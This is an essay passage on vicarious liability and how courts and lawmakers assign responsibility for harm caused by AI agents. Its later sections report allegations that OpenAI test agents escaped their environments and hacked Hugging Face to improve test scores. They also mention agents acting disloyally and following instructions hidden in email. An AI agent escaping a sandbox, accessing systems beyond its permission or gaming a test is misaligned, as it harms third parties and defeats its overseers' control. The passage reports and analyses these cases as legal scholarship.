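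Unlike the omnibus driver, who wanted his company to win, the worker in *Lloyd v Grace, Smith & Co* (1912) acted only for himself. Emily Lloyd, a widow who owned two cottages, asked a firm of solicitors how to get a better income from her property. The firm's managing clerk tricked her into signing papers that transferred the property to him, and he kept the proceeds. His employer knew nothing of the fraud and gained nothing from it. The House of Lords still made the firm pay, because it had employed the clerk to advise clients and handle their deeds, and he had cheated Lloyd while doing that work. The decision rests partly on apparent authority, since she had good reason to think she was dealing with the firm.

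For most of the twentieth century, courts relied on a formula from John Salmond's 1907 textbook. Under it, an employer was liable for acts it had authorised and for unauthorised "modes" of doing authorised acts. The result often depends on how one describes the act. The omnibus driver, for example, was both driving a bus badly and attacking a competitor. In *Bazley v. Curry* (1999), Justice McLachlin of the Supreme Court of Canada objected that the formula offers no way to choose between such descriptions, and she looked instead for the policy behind the courts' decisions.

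### Risks that come with the business

An American judge had already tried something similar in *Ira S. Bushey & Sons v United States* (1968), a case about a Coast Guard ship under repair in a floating dry dock. The repair contract gave the ship's crew access at all times. A seaman named Lane came back drunk one night and, for reasons nobody discovered, turned the wheels that controlled the dock's water valves. Water flooded one side of the dock, the ship slid off its blocks, and part of the dock sank.

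The traditional American test for liability was whether the employee was trying to serve the employer, and Lane was not trying to serve the Coast Guard. Judge Henry Friendly held the government liable anyway. He reasoned that an enterprise cannot justly disclaim responsibility for accidents characteristic of its activities, and that anyone who runs a ship can expect sailors to come back drunk. He would have decided differently if Lane had set fire to the bar where he had been drinking.

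*Bazley* concerned a charity that ran two homes for emotionally troubled children. Its staff stood in for parents, and their duties included bathing the children and putting them to bed. The charity made enquiries about a new employee, Curry, and heard that he was suitable. He was a paedophile, and he abused a boy in one of the homes. When the charity confirmed a complaint about him, it dismissed him at once.

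Curry had clearly not been furthering the charity's aims. McLachlin sorted the older decisions into cases where the worker was pursuing his employer's aims, cases where the job brought him into conflict with people, as a bouncer's does, and cases of dishonesty like the clerk's in Lloyd. In all of them, she concluded, the employer's business had created the risk that produced the wrong. A court should therefore ask whether the job had materially increased that risk, considering the opportunity for abuse, the worker's power over the victim and the victim's vulnerability. It isn't enough that the wrong happened at work during working hours. The charity was liable because it had given Curry a parent's power over the boy and private access to him.

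Judges who accept this test can still disagree about how much added risk is enough. On the same day, the same seven judges split four to three against liability in *Jacobi v. Griffiths*, where a youth club's programme director had sexually assaulted children from the club. According to the law firm Emond Harnden, the majority found that the risk created by the club's activities was too weakly connected to the harm. York University's *Vicarious Liability* presents the two judgments as rival approaches. In *Jacobi*, Justice Binnie adapted the older question of whether the worker could still be seen as doing his job, while McLachlin asked about risk.

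The close-connection test entered English law in *Lister v Hesley Hall* (2001), where the House of Lords drew on *Bazley*. A school had entrusted the care of boys in its boarding house to a warden, who abused them while he was supposed to be looking after them. Lord Millett contrasted this with a man who merely takes advantage of the opportunity that a job at a boarding school gives him. On that reasoning, a school would probably not be liable for an assault by a gardener whose duties had nothing to do with the boys.

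### Where liability stops

The supermarket chain Morrisons has lost one of these cases and won another. An employee at one of its petrol stations answered a customer's polite request with racist abuse, followed him to his car and beat him, ignoring a supervisor who tried to stop him. Dealing with customers was the employee's job, and in 2016 the Supreme Court held Morrisons liable.

The second case, *WM Morrison Supermarkets plc v Various Claimants*, which the UK Supreme Court decided in 2020, began when external auditors asked the company for its payroll data. Morrisons gave the data to Andrew Skelton, an internal auditor, to pass on. He did so, but also copied it to a personal USB stick and later published it online. 12KBW's *WM Morrison Supermarkets plc v Various Claimants*, a barristers' commentary, describes him as a "super user" with access to staff names, addresses, salaries and bank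 details. CPB Law's *Morrisons v Various Claimants* (2020) says about 100,000 employees were affected and more than 9,000 of them claimed compensation.

Skelton's colleagues lost. Skelton wanted revenge for disciplinary proceedings some months earlier, and he timed a message to newspapers for the day of the company's financial results. Lord Reed held that Skelton was not furthering his employer's business and that his motive was highly material. Skelton's job had made the leak possible, but that is not enough to make an employer liable. From the victims' side, the result is hard to reconcile with Lloyd's case, because the clerk was not furthering his firm's business either, and Skelton's colleagues were as innocent as Lloyd. The difference is that the clerk was doing the firm's work for Lloyd when he defrauded her, while Skelton was attacking his own employer.

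In *BXB*, the UK Supreme Court held that a Jehovah's Witness organisation was not liable for a rape committed by an elder. He raped a member of his congregation in Wales in 1990, at his home, while their two families were spending the afternoon together. The trial judge and the Court of Appeal had held the organisation liable, and she was to receive £62,000. The Supreme Court agreed that the elder's unpaid role was akin to employment, because the organisation assigned his work and could appoint and remove him. But it found no close connection between that role and the rape. He was not doing an elder's work at the time, and she had gone to speak to him because he was a friend in distress.

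She would probably have ended the friendship earlier if he had not been an elder, but the judges held that this causal link, too, was not enough to make the organisation liable. Her lawyer argued that an elder never takes off his "metaphorical uniform" among members of the congregation. Lord Burrows replied that, on that argument, the organisation would have to pay if the elder carelessly caused an accident while driving her family to the airport.

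In June 2026, the Privy Council, the final court of appeal for several Commonwealth countries, applied the same test and reached the opposite result. 39 Essex Chambers' *Vicarious Liability Continues to Attract Judicial Commentary at the Highest Level* (2026) describes the case. A senior immigration officer in the Bahamas had custody of a woman after a police raid, drove her to his home and raped her. The trial judge thought he was "on a frolic of his own", a phrase dating from 1834. The Privy Council held the state liable. The officer and the woman had no relationship apart from his job, and she believed she was still under arrest.

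### Control without liability

A claim can also fail because the worker was not the defendant's employee, however closely the defendant controlled him. In another June 2026 judgment, the English Court of Appeal held that Wetherspoons was not liable for two bouncers who restrained a man outside one of its pubs so forcefully that they dislocated his hip. The head doorman in effect reported to the pub's duty manager, but the bouncers worked for and were paid by a security firm, and the court held that Wetherspoons was not liable for a contractor's staff. 39 Essex Chambers notes that the security firm had gone into liquidation, so the injured man may have had no one else who could pay him damages.

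Australia imposes this liability more narrowly than England. The High Court of Australia's *Bird v DP (a pseudonym)* (2024) concerned an assistant priest who had sexually abused a five-year-old boy in 1971. The boy, known as DP, sued the Catholic diocese of Ballarat almost fifty years later. Church law gave the bishop control over the priest "at least as great as, if not greater than" an employer's. A lower court had awarded DP 230,000 Australian dollars.

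The High Court overturned the award because the priest was not an employee. Six of the seven judges refused to extend vicarious liability to relationships akin to employment. The law professor Foster (2024) reported on the day of the decision, in *HCA on Vicarious Liability of bishop for priests*, that the majority thought the employment requirement too deeply rooted to remove because legislatures and insurers had relied on it. The University of Oxford Faculty of Law's *Vicarious Liability Hits a Dead End Down Under* (2025) contrasts the decision with the law in Canada, New Zealand, England, Ireland and Singapore, which all extend vicarious liability to such relationships.

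DP also tried to argue that the diocese owed him a "non-delegable duty", but the judges would not consider the point because he had not raised it in the lower courts. A party with such a duty must ensure that whoever does the work takes reasonable care, and is liable if that person does not, even if they are not an employee. Schools owe this duty to their pupils and hospitals to their patients. The duty depends on the organisation's relationship with the victim, whereas vicarious liability depends on its relationship with the worker.

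Fifteen months later, the argument succeeded in another case, *AA v The Trustees of the Roman Catholic Church* (2026). The High Court of Australia held, by five judges to two, that a diocese was liable to a man who was abused by a priest as a child in 1969. The decision overruled an earlier one that had excluded intentional wrongs from the duty. The law firm Colin Biggers & Paisley (2026) calls the decision a significant expansion of institutions' liability. Foster (2026), in *Non-delegable duty and intentional torts*, welcomes it. He adds that the liability is strict but not absolute, because the victim must still prove a wrong by the organisation or by the person it entrusted with the work.

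### Who held authority, exposure and explanation

The table uses authority in its broad sense, not that of agency law. Exposure includes any loss that stayed with the victim.

| Case | Authority | Exposure | Explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joel | Morison set his servants' work, but only the driver could stop the cart | Morison and the driver | The driver, who knew why he was in the City |
| Limpus | The company made the rules, but only the driver could stop the manoeuvre | The company and the driver | The driver; the company could only point to its card |
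| Lloyd | The firm, which could have supervised its clerk | The firm and the clerk | The clerk, who had hidden the fraud |
| Bushey | The Coast Guard over its crew, the dock's owner over the valves | The government and Lane | Nobody, since Lane's reasons stayed unknown |
| Bazley | The charity, which hired, supervised and dismissed Curry | The charity and Curry | Curry, and the charity in part after its own inquiry |
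| Lister | The school, which ran the boarding house | The school and the warden | The warden |
| Morrison | The company, which granted the access to the data | Skelton and the colleagues whose data he published | Skelton, whose grudge decided the case |
| BXB | The organisation, which appointed and removed elders | The elder and the woman he raped | The elder; an internal committee found her allegation unproven |
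| Bird | The bishop, under church law | DP, since the priest had died | Nobody, with the priest dead |

The employers who paid had authority over the work, though none had permitted the wrong and none had a manager on the spot who could have prevented it in time. They chose who did the work and what access he had, and they could supervise or dismiss him. Vicarious liability could be read as a doctrine that gives little weight to explanation, but reading it as exposure to cost without authority is only half right.

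But authority over the work is not enough to create exposure. The bishop in DP's case and the pub in the bouncers' case both closely controlled the work and paid nothing. Lord Reed said in 2016 that control was of limited importance as a reason for making employers pay. The doctrine places exposure on a party that usually had authority over the job, whether or not it had authority over the act.

The point about explanation is stronger. Under vicarious liability, an employer cannot avoid paying by showing how careful it was, and the victim does not have to find out what the employer knew. DP also sued the diocese for negligence, but that claim failed because the judge did not accept that the diocese knew, or ought to have known, of the danger by 1971. In Bushey, the government had to pay although nobody learned why Lane turned the wheels. An employer that accepts liability can pay the claim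 without telling the victim how the wrong happened.

The victim still has to prove what the worker did and how it related to his job. Evidence of why he did it can be decisive, as it was in Skelton's case.

### Deterrence

Lord Pearce said in 1965 that vicarious liability had grown "from social convenience and rough justice" rather than from any clear principle. 1 Crown Office Row's *The Supreme Court Examine Vicarious Liability for Rape* (2023) describes the remark as still apt. Judges and scholars have nevertheless offered reasons for the doctrine, of which deterrence is the easiest to quantify.

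Suppose a delivery company forbids its drivers to race, but each year there is a 1 per cent chance that one will race anyway and cause a loss of 500,000 euros. The expected loss is 0.01 × 500,000, or 5,000 euros a year. Speed limiters that would prevent the accident cost 3,000 euros a year, so fitting them saves an average of 2,000 euros a year across everyone affected.

If the company is liable for forbidden acts, it fits the limiters, because their price of 3,000 euros is less than the expected loss of 5,000 euros. If its ban on racing were a defence, it would save the 3,000 euros and leave the public with the whole expected loss. Making the driver liable would not solve the problem. If he has savings of 20,000 euros and a court can take no more than that, his expected loss is 200 euros a year, far less than the price of the limiters.

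The result depends on the company expecting to pay in full:

| Rule and circumstances | Expected damages without limiters | Cost of limiters | Does the company fit them? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liable for forbidden acts | 5,000 | 3,000 | Yes |
| Not liable if it forbade the act | 0 | 3,000 | No |
| Liable, but only half of victims claim | 2,500 | 3,000 | No |
| Liable, but with assets of only 200,000 | 2,000 | 3,000 | No |

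Insurance can weaken the incentive too. If the insurer charges the same premium whether or not the vans have limiters, the company gains nothing by fitting them.

An employer that must pay whether or not it was careless has a reason to take precautions that no court would have checked. Negligence law could also give the company a reason to act, since a court could find it careless for not spending 3,000 euros to prevent 5,000 euros of expected harm. But McLachlin argued in Bazley that negligence claims cover only part of what an employer can do, because evidence disappears and a company may meet its industry's standard when it could easily have done better.

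Friendly doubted that deterrence could justify the result in Bushey, because the dock's owner could have put locks on its valves and was less likely to do so if the shipowner had to pay. Deterrence also works poorly when claims are brought decades later. The prospect of a lawsuit in 2020 can have done little to change how a bishop supervised his priests in 1971. English courts have not relied on deterrence, as Lord Reed observed in 2017.

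### Spreading losses

McLachlin thought employers were often in the best position to spread losses. A loss of 500,000 euros could ruin an injured pedestrian, but a company with 100,000 customers could insure against it or recover it by charging each customer five euros more. A worker seldom has the money to pay a large judgment.

The argument supports making someone with money pay, but it doesn't show why that should be the employer. On its own, it would let the pedestrian sue any rich company with a van parked nearby. A public compensation fund would spread the loss even more widely, and nobody would have to prove an employment relationship. In *BXB*, the UK Supreme Court accepted that the organisation was better able to pay than the elder, but said that this did not justify extending liability beyond its principled limits.

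Charities are another difficulty, because many sell nothing and so have no prices to raise. The Canadian judges in Bazley still refused to exempt them, because the charity had increased the risk to the boy and he had not. That reasoning depends on who created the danger rather than on who can spread the cost.

### Enterprise risk

Lord Burrows regards that kind of argument as the core of the doctrine. Whoever benefits from a worker's activities should also bear the cost of the wrongs he commits in the course of them. This accounts for the liability of the omnibus company, which gained when its drivers beat their rivals to passengers, and for the liability in Bushey, where the Coast Guard needed a crew and had to take sailors as they are. It also explains why an employer pays even for a wrong that no reasonable precaution would have prevented.

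The argument from benefit and risk does much less to show where liability should end. Wetherspoons benefited from having bouncers at its door whoever paid their wages, and the risk of violence was the same. If only benefit and risk mattered, a pub could not avoid liability by hiring a security firm. Morrisons benefited from Skelton's work as an auditor, and that work required the access he abused. The seven Canadian judges who had just agreed on a test of enterprise risk in Bazley disagreed about how to apply it to a youth club.

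Australia's High Court went further in DP's case, holding that it is wrong to infer vicarious liability from fault or risk because the doctrine is about attributing liability, according to Lander & Rogers' *The High Court affirms vicarious liability is limited to employment relationships*. In England, Lord Hobhouse had cautioned in 2001 that the reasons for a rule differ from the criteria for applying it. The UK Supreme Court follows him and uses policy only as a final check in difficult cases. Policy that courts consult mainly after reaching an answer can justify the doctrine in general without explaining its limits.

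### What the worker still owes

The employer's liability does not release the worker from his own. In a different Lister case, *Lister v Romford Ice and Cold Storage* (1957), a lorry driver reversed carelessly and injured his workmate, who was also his father. The father won damages from their employer, whose insurers paid. The insurers then sued the son in the company's name to get the money back. The House of Lords held, by three to two, that the son had to reimburse the company because his contract of employment required him to drive with reasonable care.

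If insurers had used the decision regularly, it would have undone much of the doctrine's effect, since the whole loss could have fallen on the person least able to pay. British insurers later agreed among themselves not to bring such claims unless the worker had colluded or committed wilful misconduct. The shoe shop's courier could therefore lose his job over the injury to the pedestrian's wrist, but he is unlikely to have to pay for it.

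## How have courts and lawmakers treated harm by AI agents?

An employer is vicariously liable for its courier's carelessness because the courier committed a wrong. An owner has no such liability for software, which cannot commit one. The *Restatement (Third) of Agency* treats a computer program as its user's instrument, not as an agent. Under a comment to section 1.04, a user whose program malfunctions in a way that neither the user nor the designer expected is therefore in the same legal position as someone whose van or cash register broke down.

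People whom an AI agent harms therefore need another legal ground. Suppose the shoe shop runs a second agent, which tidies the delivery calendar that the shop shares with a small courier firm. The agent mistakes a week of bookings for duplicates and deletes them, and the courier firm loses 6,000 euros. It could try four arguments:

| Ground | What the courier firm would argue | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
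| The shop's own act | The shop deleted the bookings, using software as its tool | Many wrongs require knowledge or intent, and nobody at the shop may have had either |
| Negligence | The shop failed to take reasonable care, and this caused a foreseeable loss | A careful shop owes nothing |
| Product liability | The supplier sold defective software | The rules mostly cover injuries and damaged property, not a business's lost income |
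| Agency | The supplier ran the software on the shop's behalf, so the supplier was the shop's agent | The supplier may only have sold a tool |

The courier firm is worse off than if a person had made the mistake. If one of the shop's clerks had carelessly deleted the bookings, the shop would have to pay even if it had chosen and supervised her well. With software, the firm must show that the shop itself was careless. It might point out that the shop let the agent delete entries when the job only required editing them. If the shop had followed good practice throughout, the firm would probably have to bear the 6,000-euro loss.

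Product liability does not require carelessness. The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive (2024) expressly treats software as a product and applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. But it covers only death, injury, damage to property and the loss of private data, so a firm that has lost business records and a week's income cannot claim for those losses under the directive.

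### When words do the damage

Courts have found it easiest to hold companies responsible for what their systems tell people. After his grandmother died in November 2022, Jake Moffatt went to Air Canada's website to book flights between Vancouver and Toronto. The site's chatbot told him that he could pay the normal price and apply for the reduced bereavement fare within 90 days. But its answer linked to a page where the airline ruled out reductions after the trip. He spent more than 1,600 Canadian dollars on the two flights, and Air Canada refused to refund the difference.

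British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which handles small claims, ruled for the customer in *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024). The airline had argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. *AB 316* (2025), an analysis by California's Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, quotes the tribunal's reply. The tribunal said Air Canada was in effect calling the chatbot "a separate legal entity that is responsible for its own actions", when it was just part of the airline's website. The tribunal also saw no reason why a customer should trust one page of the site more than another.

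The tribunal found Air Canada liable for negligent misrepresentation. The airline owed its customers a duty to take reasonable care that its chatbot was accurate and had not done so, and Moffatt had reasonably relied on the chatbot's answer. The tribunal awarded him 650.88 Canadian dollars, or 812.02 with interest and fees. It decided the case without knowing how the chatbot worked, because the airline supplied no evidence on this. The decision does not bind other courts, but lawyers and legislators often cite it because a large company had tried to blame its software.

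Google's dispute in Germany began with AI Overviews, summaries that a language model writes and Google places among its search results. In January 2026, searches for a publishing house and the German word for "scam" produced overviews that opened with "Yes" and described subscription traps and unexpected bills. The model had confused the publisher with other companies. The publisher's lawyers complained on 2 February. Google replied that it could not process complaints sent to that address and referred them to an online form, and three weeks later it asked for more information.

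On 28 May, the Munich regional court, LG München I (2026), prohibited Google from repeating most of the claims about the publisher and a related company. Each breach could bring a fine of up to 250,000 euros. The publishers had not asked for damages in these proceedings, and German courts can grant such an order without proof of fault.

According to The Decoder's *Landmark German ruling declares Google's AI Overviews are Google's own words* (2026), the judges treated the overview as Google's own statement because it made claims that appeared in none of the linked pages. They reasoned that only Google controls the algorithms and can compare a summary with its sources. Google argued that users can check the links and know not to trust AI blindly. The judges answered that a reader can understand the text on its own, and that the feature would lose much of its value if everyone considered it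 unreliable. They were also concerned that the publishers would have nobody to sue if the overview did not count as Google's statement, since the linked websites had not made the false claims.

German courts had previously given search engines more protection. An operator that merely listed other people's pages was liable only after someone notified it of an obvious violation, because having to check everything in advance would have made search engines unworkable. Vetrugno (2026), in *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?*, explains that the Munich judges saw no such need for overviews, because the links already help people find information. He sees recent rulings from Frankfurt, Hamburg and Hamm as moving in the same direction. The Hamm case may go to Germany's Federal Court of Justice, and Google plans to appeal the Munich decision, according to So (2026), in *Google pushes back against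 major Munich court ruling*.

A Berlin court disagreed with the Munich court four days later. A perfume company had complained to LG Berlin II (2026) about AI-generated search content on imitations of its scents. The law firm Grünecker's *AI Search Engines Before German Courts* (2026) reports that the judges rejected its trade mark and unfair competition claims. They thought that users understand such a summary as drawn from other people's websites, and that the operator only provides the technical framework. The outcomes differed partly because the claimants relied on different laws. The perfume company needed the summary to count as the operator's own commercial communication, while the publishers in the Munich case complained of falsehoods about themselves. But the courts also disagreed about whose words a summary contains, and a higher court will have to settle that.

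These rulings cover part of what the shoe shop's refund agent does. If the agent writes to a customer that she can keep the shoes and get a refund, the shop would struggle to get out of the promise by blaming the software. Courts are used to dealing with companies over text they publish, and a judge can hold a company responsible without deciding what an AI agent is.

### When software turns people down

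When an AI agent takes an action rather than makes a statement, a court has to decide whose action it was. In Amazon's case against Perplexity, the Ninth Circuit attributed the visits by Perplexity's shopping assistant to the users who sent it. A dispute over hiring software raises the same question about decisions that affect people's lives.

Derek Mobley, a Black man over forty who has anxiety and depression, says he applied for more than 100 jobs with employers that used Workday's software to screen applicants. All of them turned him down. He sent one application at 12:55 a.m. and received the rejection less than an hour later. In February 2023, he sued Workday for discrimination but did not sue any of the employers. Workday argued that the law applies to employers and that it only sells software.

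In *Mobley v. Workday, Inc.* (2024), Rita Lin, a federal trial judge in northern California, allowed a discrimination case against Workday to continue. The federal laws against discrimination define an employer to include "any agent of" an employer. Mobley alleged that Workday's customers had delegated to it the task of rejecting applicants, which is traditionally done by employers. If that is true, Workday is their agent and is liable for its own discrimination. Workday is a company, and companies can be agents, so the rule about computer programs did not matter and Lin did not hold that the software was an agent.

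The judge dismissed the claims that Workday had meant to discriminate. The remaining claims are for disparate impact, which means that a selection method disproportionately excludes a protected group, whether or not anyone intended it to. These claims are much easier to bring against a company that uses software, because plaintiffs don't have to prove discriminatory intent, either in the software or in the people who built it.

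The theory is weakest on control. Under the *Restatement*, an agent acts subject to its principal's control, but employers cannot inspect Workday's scoring rules or watch them operate. Chang (2026) argues in *Algorithm as Agent* that the principal needs only a right of control and does not have to use it. An employer can cancel the contract, switch off a feature, audit the results or overrule a rejection. Chang would treat a vendor as an agent if its product carries weight in the decision. That test would exclude a company that supplies a database of applicants without scoring them.

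In Aghion and Tirole's terms, most of these powers give the employer only formal authority. An employer that does not know why the software ranked someone last has little reason to overrule the ranking. If Chang is right, the employer's formal authority is enough to make the vendor its agent, and the vendor should be liable because it has real authority over the shortlist.

The case also shows how hard it can be to get an explanation. Maatman, Brown and Underwood, in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday’s Motion*, report that in May 2026 a magistrate judge let Workday keep its bias tests secret. The tests were privileged because Workday's lawyers had selected the data and wanted the results for legal advice. She also refused to make Workday produce its customers' applicant data, because it had no legal right to demand that data from them. Some of those customers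 had told the plaintiffs to get the data from Workday. She did order Workday to hand over its official reports on the make-up of its own workforce, since it uses the same tools to hire.

In June 2026, Lin ruled on claims the plaintiffs had added under California's employment law. Workday argued that its liability must depend on its customers' liability. She disagreed, because that law makes an agent directly liable for its own part in the hiring. Vicarious liability, by contrast, makes a principal liable for what its agent does.

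In May 2025, Lin gave preliminary approval for applicants to pursue the age claim together, and more than 15,000 people have joined. On 10 November 2026, Workday asked her to break up that group and to refuse the plaintiffs' request for wider groups (Bot Mutiny, *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action*, 2026). Workday says that it made none of the decisions, that its customers configure the features themselves, and that for most of those who joined, there is no evidence that its AI ever scored them. It adds that applicants report the same rejections and silence from 112 employers that had switched on a disputed feature as from almost 500 that had not.

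If the comparison is sound, it could weaken the plaintiffs' case by suggesting that the features made little difference. But similar complaints about two groups of employers do not measure how often each group rejected older applicants. The data the plaintiffs obtained does not include ages, and Workday uses that gap to challenge their expert. Lin will hear both motions on 9 March 2027. No court has yet decided whether the software discriminated against anyone, and nobody has won any money.

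### California's ban on blaming the machine

California has banned the kind of argument that Air Canada tried. *Assembly Bill No. 316* (2025), now section 1714.46 of the state's Civil Code, applies when a plaintiff alleges that AI caused harm. A defendant who "developed, modified, or used" the AI may not argue that it "autonomously caused the harm". The law's definition of AI is broad enough to include the refund agent and Workday's scoring features.

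LegiScan's *CA AB316* (2025) records that the bill passed the Senate 38 to 0 and the Assembly, in its final vote, 78 to 0. The industry groups Chamber of Progress and TechNet opposed it in committee. TechNet feared that it would create strict liability (liability without fault) and remove arguments about foreseeability. The committee's staff replied that the bill did not change the basis of liability and only removed a theoretical defence, which nobody seemed to have used in California and which would probably have failed.

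The final text addresses TechNet's worry by still allowing a defendant to raise any other defence and bring evidence on causation, foreseeability, and the fault of other people or companies. If the courier firm sued the shoe shop in California, the shop could not argue that the agent deleted the bookings by itself, but it could argue that the supplier's update was to blame, that the firm should have kept a copy of its calendar, or that nobody could reasonably have expected the agent to mistake bookings for duplicates.

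The last of these arguments may restore much of what the law removes. In a Californian negligence case, the manufacturer of Matthias's adaptive lift could still argue that nobody could have predicted the lift's behaviour, and this argument sounds stronger the more unpredictable the system is. A judge could answer that deploying an unpredictable system with wide access is itself careless, since some damage was foreseeable even if the particular accident was not. Section 1714.46 does not specify which view a judge should take.

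The law also does not specify who is responsible when several companies built and ran the agent. The supplier can blame the shop's settings, and the shop can blame the supplier's model, but each must attribute the fault to a person or company rather than to the agent itself.

### The suit against OpenAI

The first important test of the section may be a lawsuit that Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), a small non-profit, filed against OpenAI in San Francisco on 29 September 2026. In July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and is not a party to the lawsuit. The following are LASST's allegations, on which no court had ruled at the time of filing.

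LASST says OpenAI broke California's law against unauthorised computer access. Lotz (2026), in *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack*, reports that the complaint says the agents "knowingly" accessed Hugging Face, and that OpenAI employees or officers caused this either with actual knowledge or in "willful blindness", which means deliberately avoiding the facts. The claim about employees and officers matters because software may not be able to know anything in the legal sense. If the court agrees that it cannot, LASST will need to show that a person knew or deliberately avoided finding out.

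As evidence of that, LASST cites how OpenAI set up the tests. *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again* (Constantin, 2026) reports LASST's claim that OpenAI ran them without the classifiers meant to stop high-risk cyber activity. Lotz adds the allegation that some of the tasks could not be solved as intended. On this account, people at OpenAI created conditions in which attacking Hugging Face was a likely way for the agents to succeed, though no one at the company decided to attack it.

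LASST cites section 1714.46 to stop OpenAI from arguing that its agents acted alone. The Ninth Circuit's reasoning about Perplexity could also help LASST. If an agent is a tool and whoever sends it is the one who accesses the computer, OpenAI is the obvious candidate for the sender, because these tests involved no outside customer. But that ruling concerned a shopping assistant following its users' instructions, and a judge in San Francisco may well think that breaking out of a test is too different.

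LASST does not ask for damages. It sued under California's Unfair Competition Law, which lets private parties seek only injunctions and the return of money. A plaintiff must also have lost money or property itself, and LASST says it had to divert staff and funds to deal with the hack. California's Supreme Court accepted a similar argument from a doctors' association in 2023, provided the spending served the organisation's existing mission and was not merely preparation for the lawsuit.

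The order LASST wants would bar OpenAI from "knowingly accessing or causing to be accessed" other people's computers without authorisation, and from unfair practices that threaten the public with serious harm. The word "knowingly" could limit the effect of the first part. If agents broke out of another test and nobody at OpenAI noticed for a week, the company could say it had not knowingly accessed anything. The second part could reach further because it concerns how OpenAI develops its systems.

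An OpenAI spokesperson called the Hugging Face breach a serious incident and the lawsuit "completely without merit". Constantin reports that CNBC described the lawsuit as apparently the first public case that seeks to hold an AI developer liable for harm by its own rogue systems. If LASST wins, Hugging Face will receive nothing, but OpenAI will have to change what it does or risk punishment for contempt of court.

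Regulators can also act without waiting for a victim to sue. Bloomberg reported on 4 December 2026, according to Reuters, that the European Commission planned to open formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic as soon as that month. Both companies had disclosed that agents had escaped from test environments and hacked other systems. The Commission can fine a provider up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher. Some lawyers think the AI Act's research exemption covers such tests.

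### Products, employees or companies

Scholars disagree about which existing body of law suits AI agents best. In *Liability for AI Agents* (2025), Maarten Herbosch thinks they are mostly like other products. He uses economic analysis to identify which rules would lead developers and deployers to take the right amount of care, and concludes that tort law needs adjustments rather than a new system. For example, when it is hard to prove what caused a loss, courts can borrow from medical negligence law, which deals with the same problem when a patient might have died even with proper treatment. He would also treat poor training data as a manufacturing defect, which would make the maker liable even if it had taken proper care.

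Noam Kolt's *Governing AI Agents* (2025) finds agency law more useful for diagnosing the problems with AI agents than for solving them. Like a human agent, an AI agent may have information its principal lacks, must exercise discretion, and may not serve the principal loyally. But Kolt doubts that pay, monitoring and the threat of punishment, which are used to control human agents, will work as well on systems that make uninterpretable decisions at great speed and scale.

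*AI Agents and the Law* (2025), by the computer scientist Mark Riedl and the law professor Deven Desai, compares how lawyers and computer scientists think about agents. Both know that instructions are always incomplete. Lawyers deal with this through implied authority, and computer scientists through value alignment, the attempt to make a system pursue what people actually want. Riedl and Desai think computer scientists have given too little attention to loyalty and to the outsiders who deal with an agent. A shopping agent that quietly favours sellers who pay its developer would breach the duty of loyalty that a human agent owes, even if it bought exactly the product its user requested.

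A more radical approach is to give AI its own legal form. In *Artificial Intelligence and Interspecific Law* (2023), Daniel Gervais and John Nay argue that the legal system may be readier for this than most people think. In some US states, an AI system may be able to run a limited liability company that has no human members. Such a company can own property, and victims could sue it.

But they could only claim what the company owned. If the shoe shop put its calendar agent into a company with 1,000 euros in the bank, the courier firm could win its 6,000-euro claim and still recover only 1,000 euros. The shop would not have to pay the rest, even though it chose the agent and gave it access. Lawmakers could require such companies to hold enough capital or insurance, but without such a rule, the legal form would mainly help the people behind the agent.

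### Where the employee analogy works and where it fails

The case for treating agents like employees rests on the reasons judges give for vicarious liability. A company that deploys an agent chooses it, decides what access it has, can withdraw it, and profits from its work. Mistakes in following vague instructions are a characteristic risk of using AI agents, as drunken sailors are of operating ships. Forbidding an act in the agent's instructions should not protect its owner from liability, just as the omnibus company's card to its drivers did not protect the company.

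Because an AI agent cannot itself commit a wrong, courts would first have to decide which of its actions to treat as wrongful. They could ask whether a human who did the same thing would have been liable. The calendar agent would probably fail that test, since a sensible clerk would have called before deleting a week of bookings. But agents fail differently from people, and one might find a thousand real duplicates that a clerk would have missed, then make a single absurd mistake. Comparing it to a clerk on that one entry ignores the rest of its work, but judging it by its average performance would leave the courier firm without compensation.

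Wrongs that depend on a state of mind, such as fraud, are harder still. In *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions* (2024), Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin suggest holding the people and companies behind AI to objective standards of conduct, so that nobody has to ask what the software intended.

The rule about frolics is harder to transfer. An interaction-based proposal from 2026 likens "autonomous drift", in which an agent departs from its task, to the cases about drivers who left their route. Committee staff analysing California's bill asked whether owners of a rogue AI would use the same argument as a defence, claiming that it had acted outside the scope of its duties.

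An employer's liability for a human worker depends heavily on whose business the worker was doing. Skelton's grudge against Morrisons helped put his leak outside the scope of his job. An AI agent has no grudges or private business, and when it misbehaves it is usually still pursuing the goal somebody gave it, by means nobody wanted. LASST says OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face to get data that would improve their test scores. The alleged break-in resembles the case in which an employer had to pay because its omnibus driver blocked a rival to win passengers.

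If judges treated every surprising act as a frolic, companies would escape liability in the cases where they had the least control over what they had released. An agent comes closer to a frolic when it does a stranger's business, for example by emptying its owner's customer list because of an instruction hidden in an email. But a company that connects an agent to its inbox can expect such emails, so the argument from enterprise risk still supports holding the company liable, as it did for the charity that gave Curry private access to the children.

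The analogy is weakest on what the worker stands to lose. A clerk who deletes the wrong bookings may lose her wages, her savings and her chance of another job, which gives her a reason to check before she acts. The victim can sue her as well as her employer, though she may have little money to pay. An AI agent has nothing to lose, so liability can only influence it through the people who build, configure and supervise it. That is a reason to make their liability stricter than an employer's, because the prospect of a lawsuit can make only them more careful. Under negligence law, however, their liability is less strict, because the courier firm has to prove that they were at fault, which it would not have to prove against a human clerk's employer.

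An AI agent's mistakes can also spread further than an employee's. A careless clerk harms the customers of one shop, and her employer can retrain her. If a supplier sells the same calendar agent to 5,000 shops, a single faulty update could delete bookings in all of them on the same morning, and only the supplier could fix the fault. Under vicarious liability, each courier firm would claim against the shop it worked with, and the shop would then have to recover its loss from the supplier, if their contract allowed it.

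## Who bears the loss in practice?

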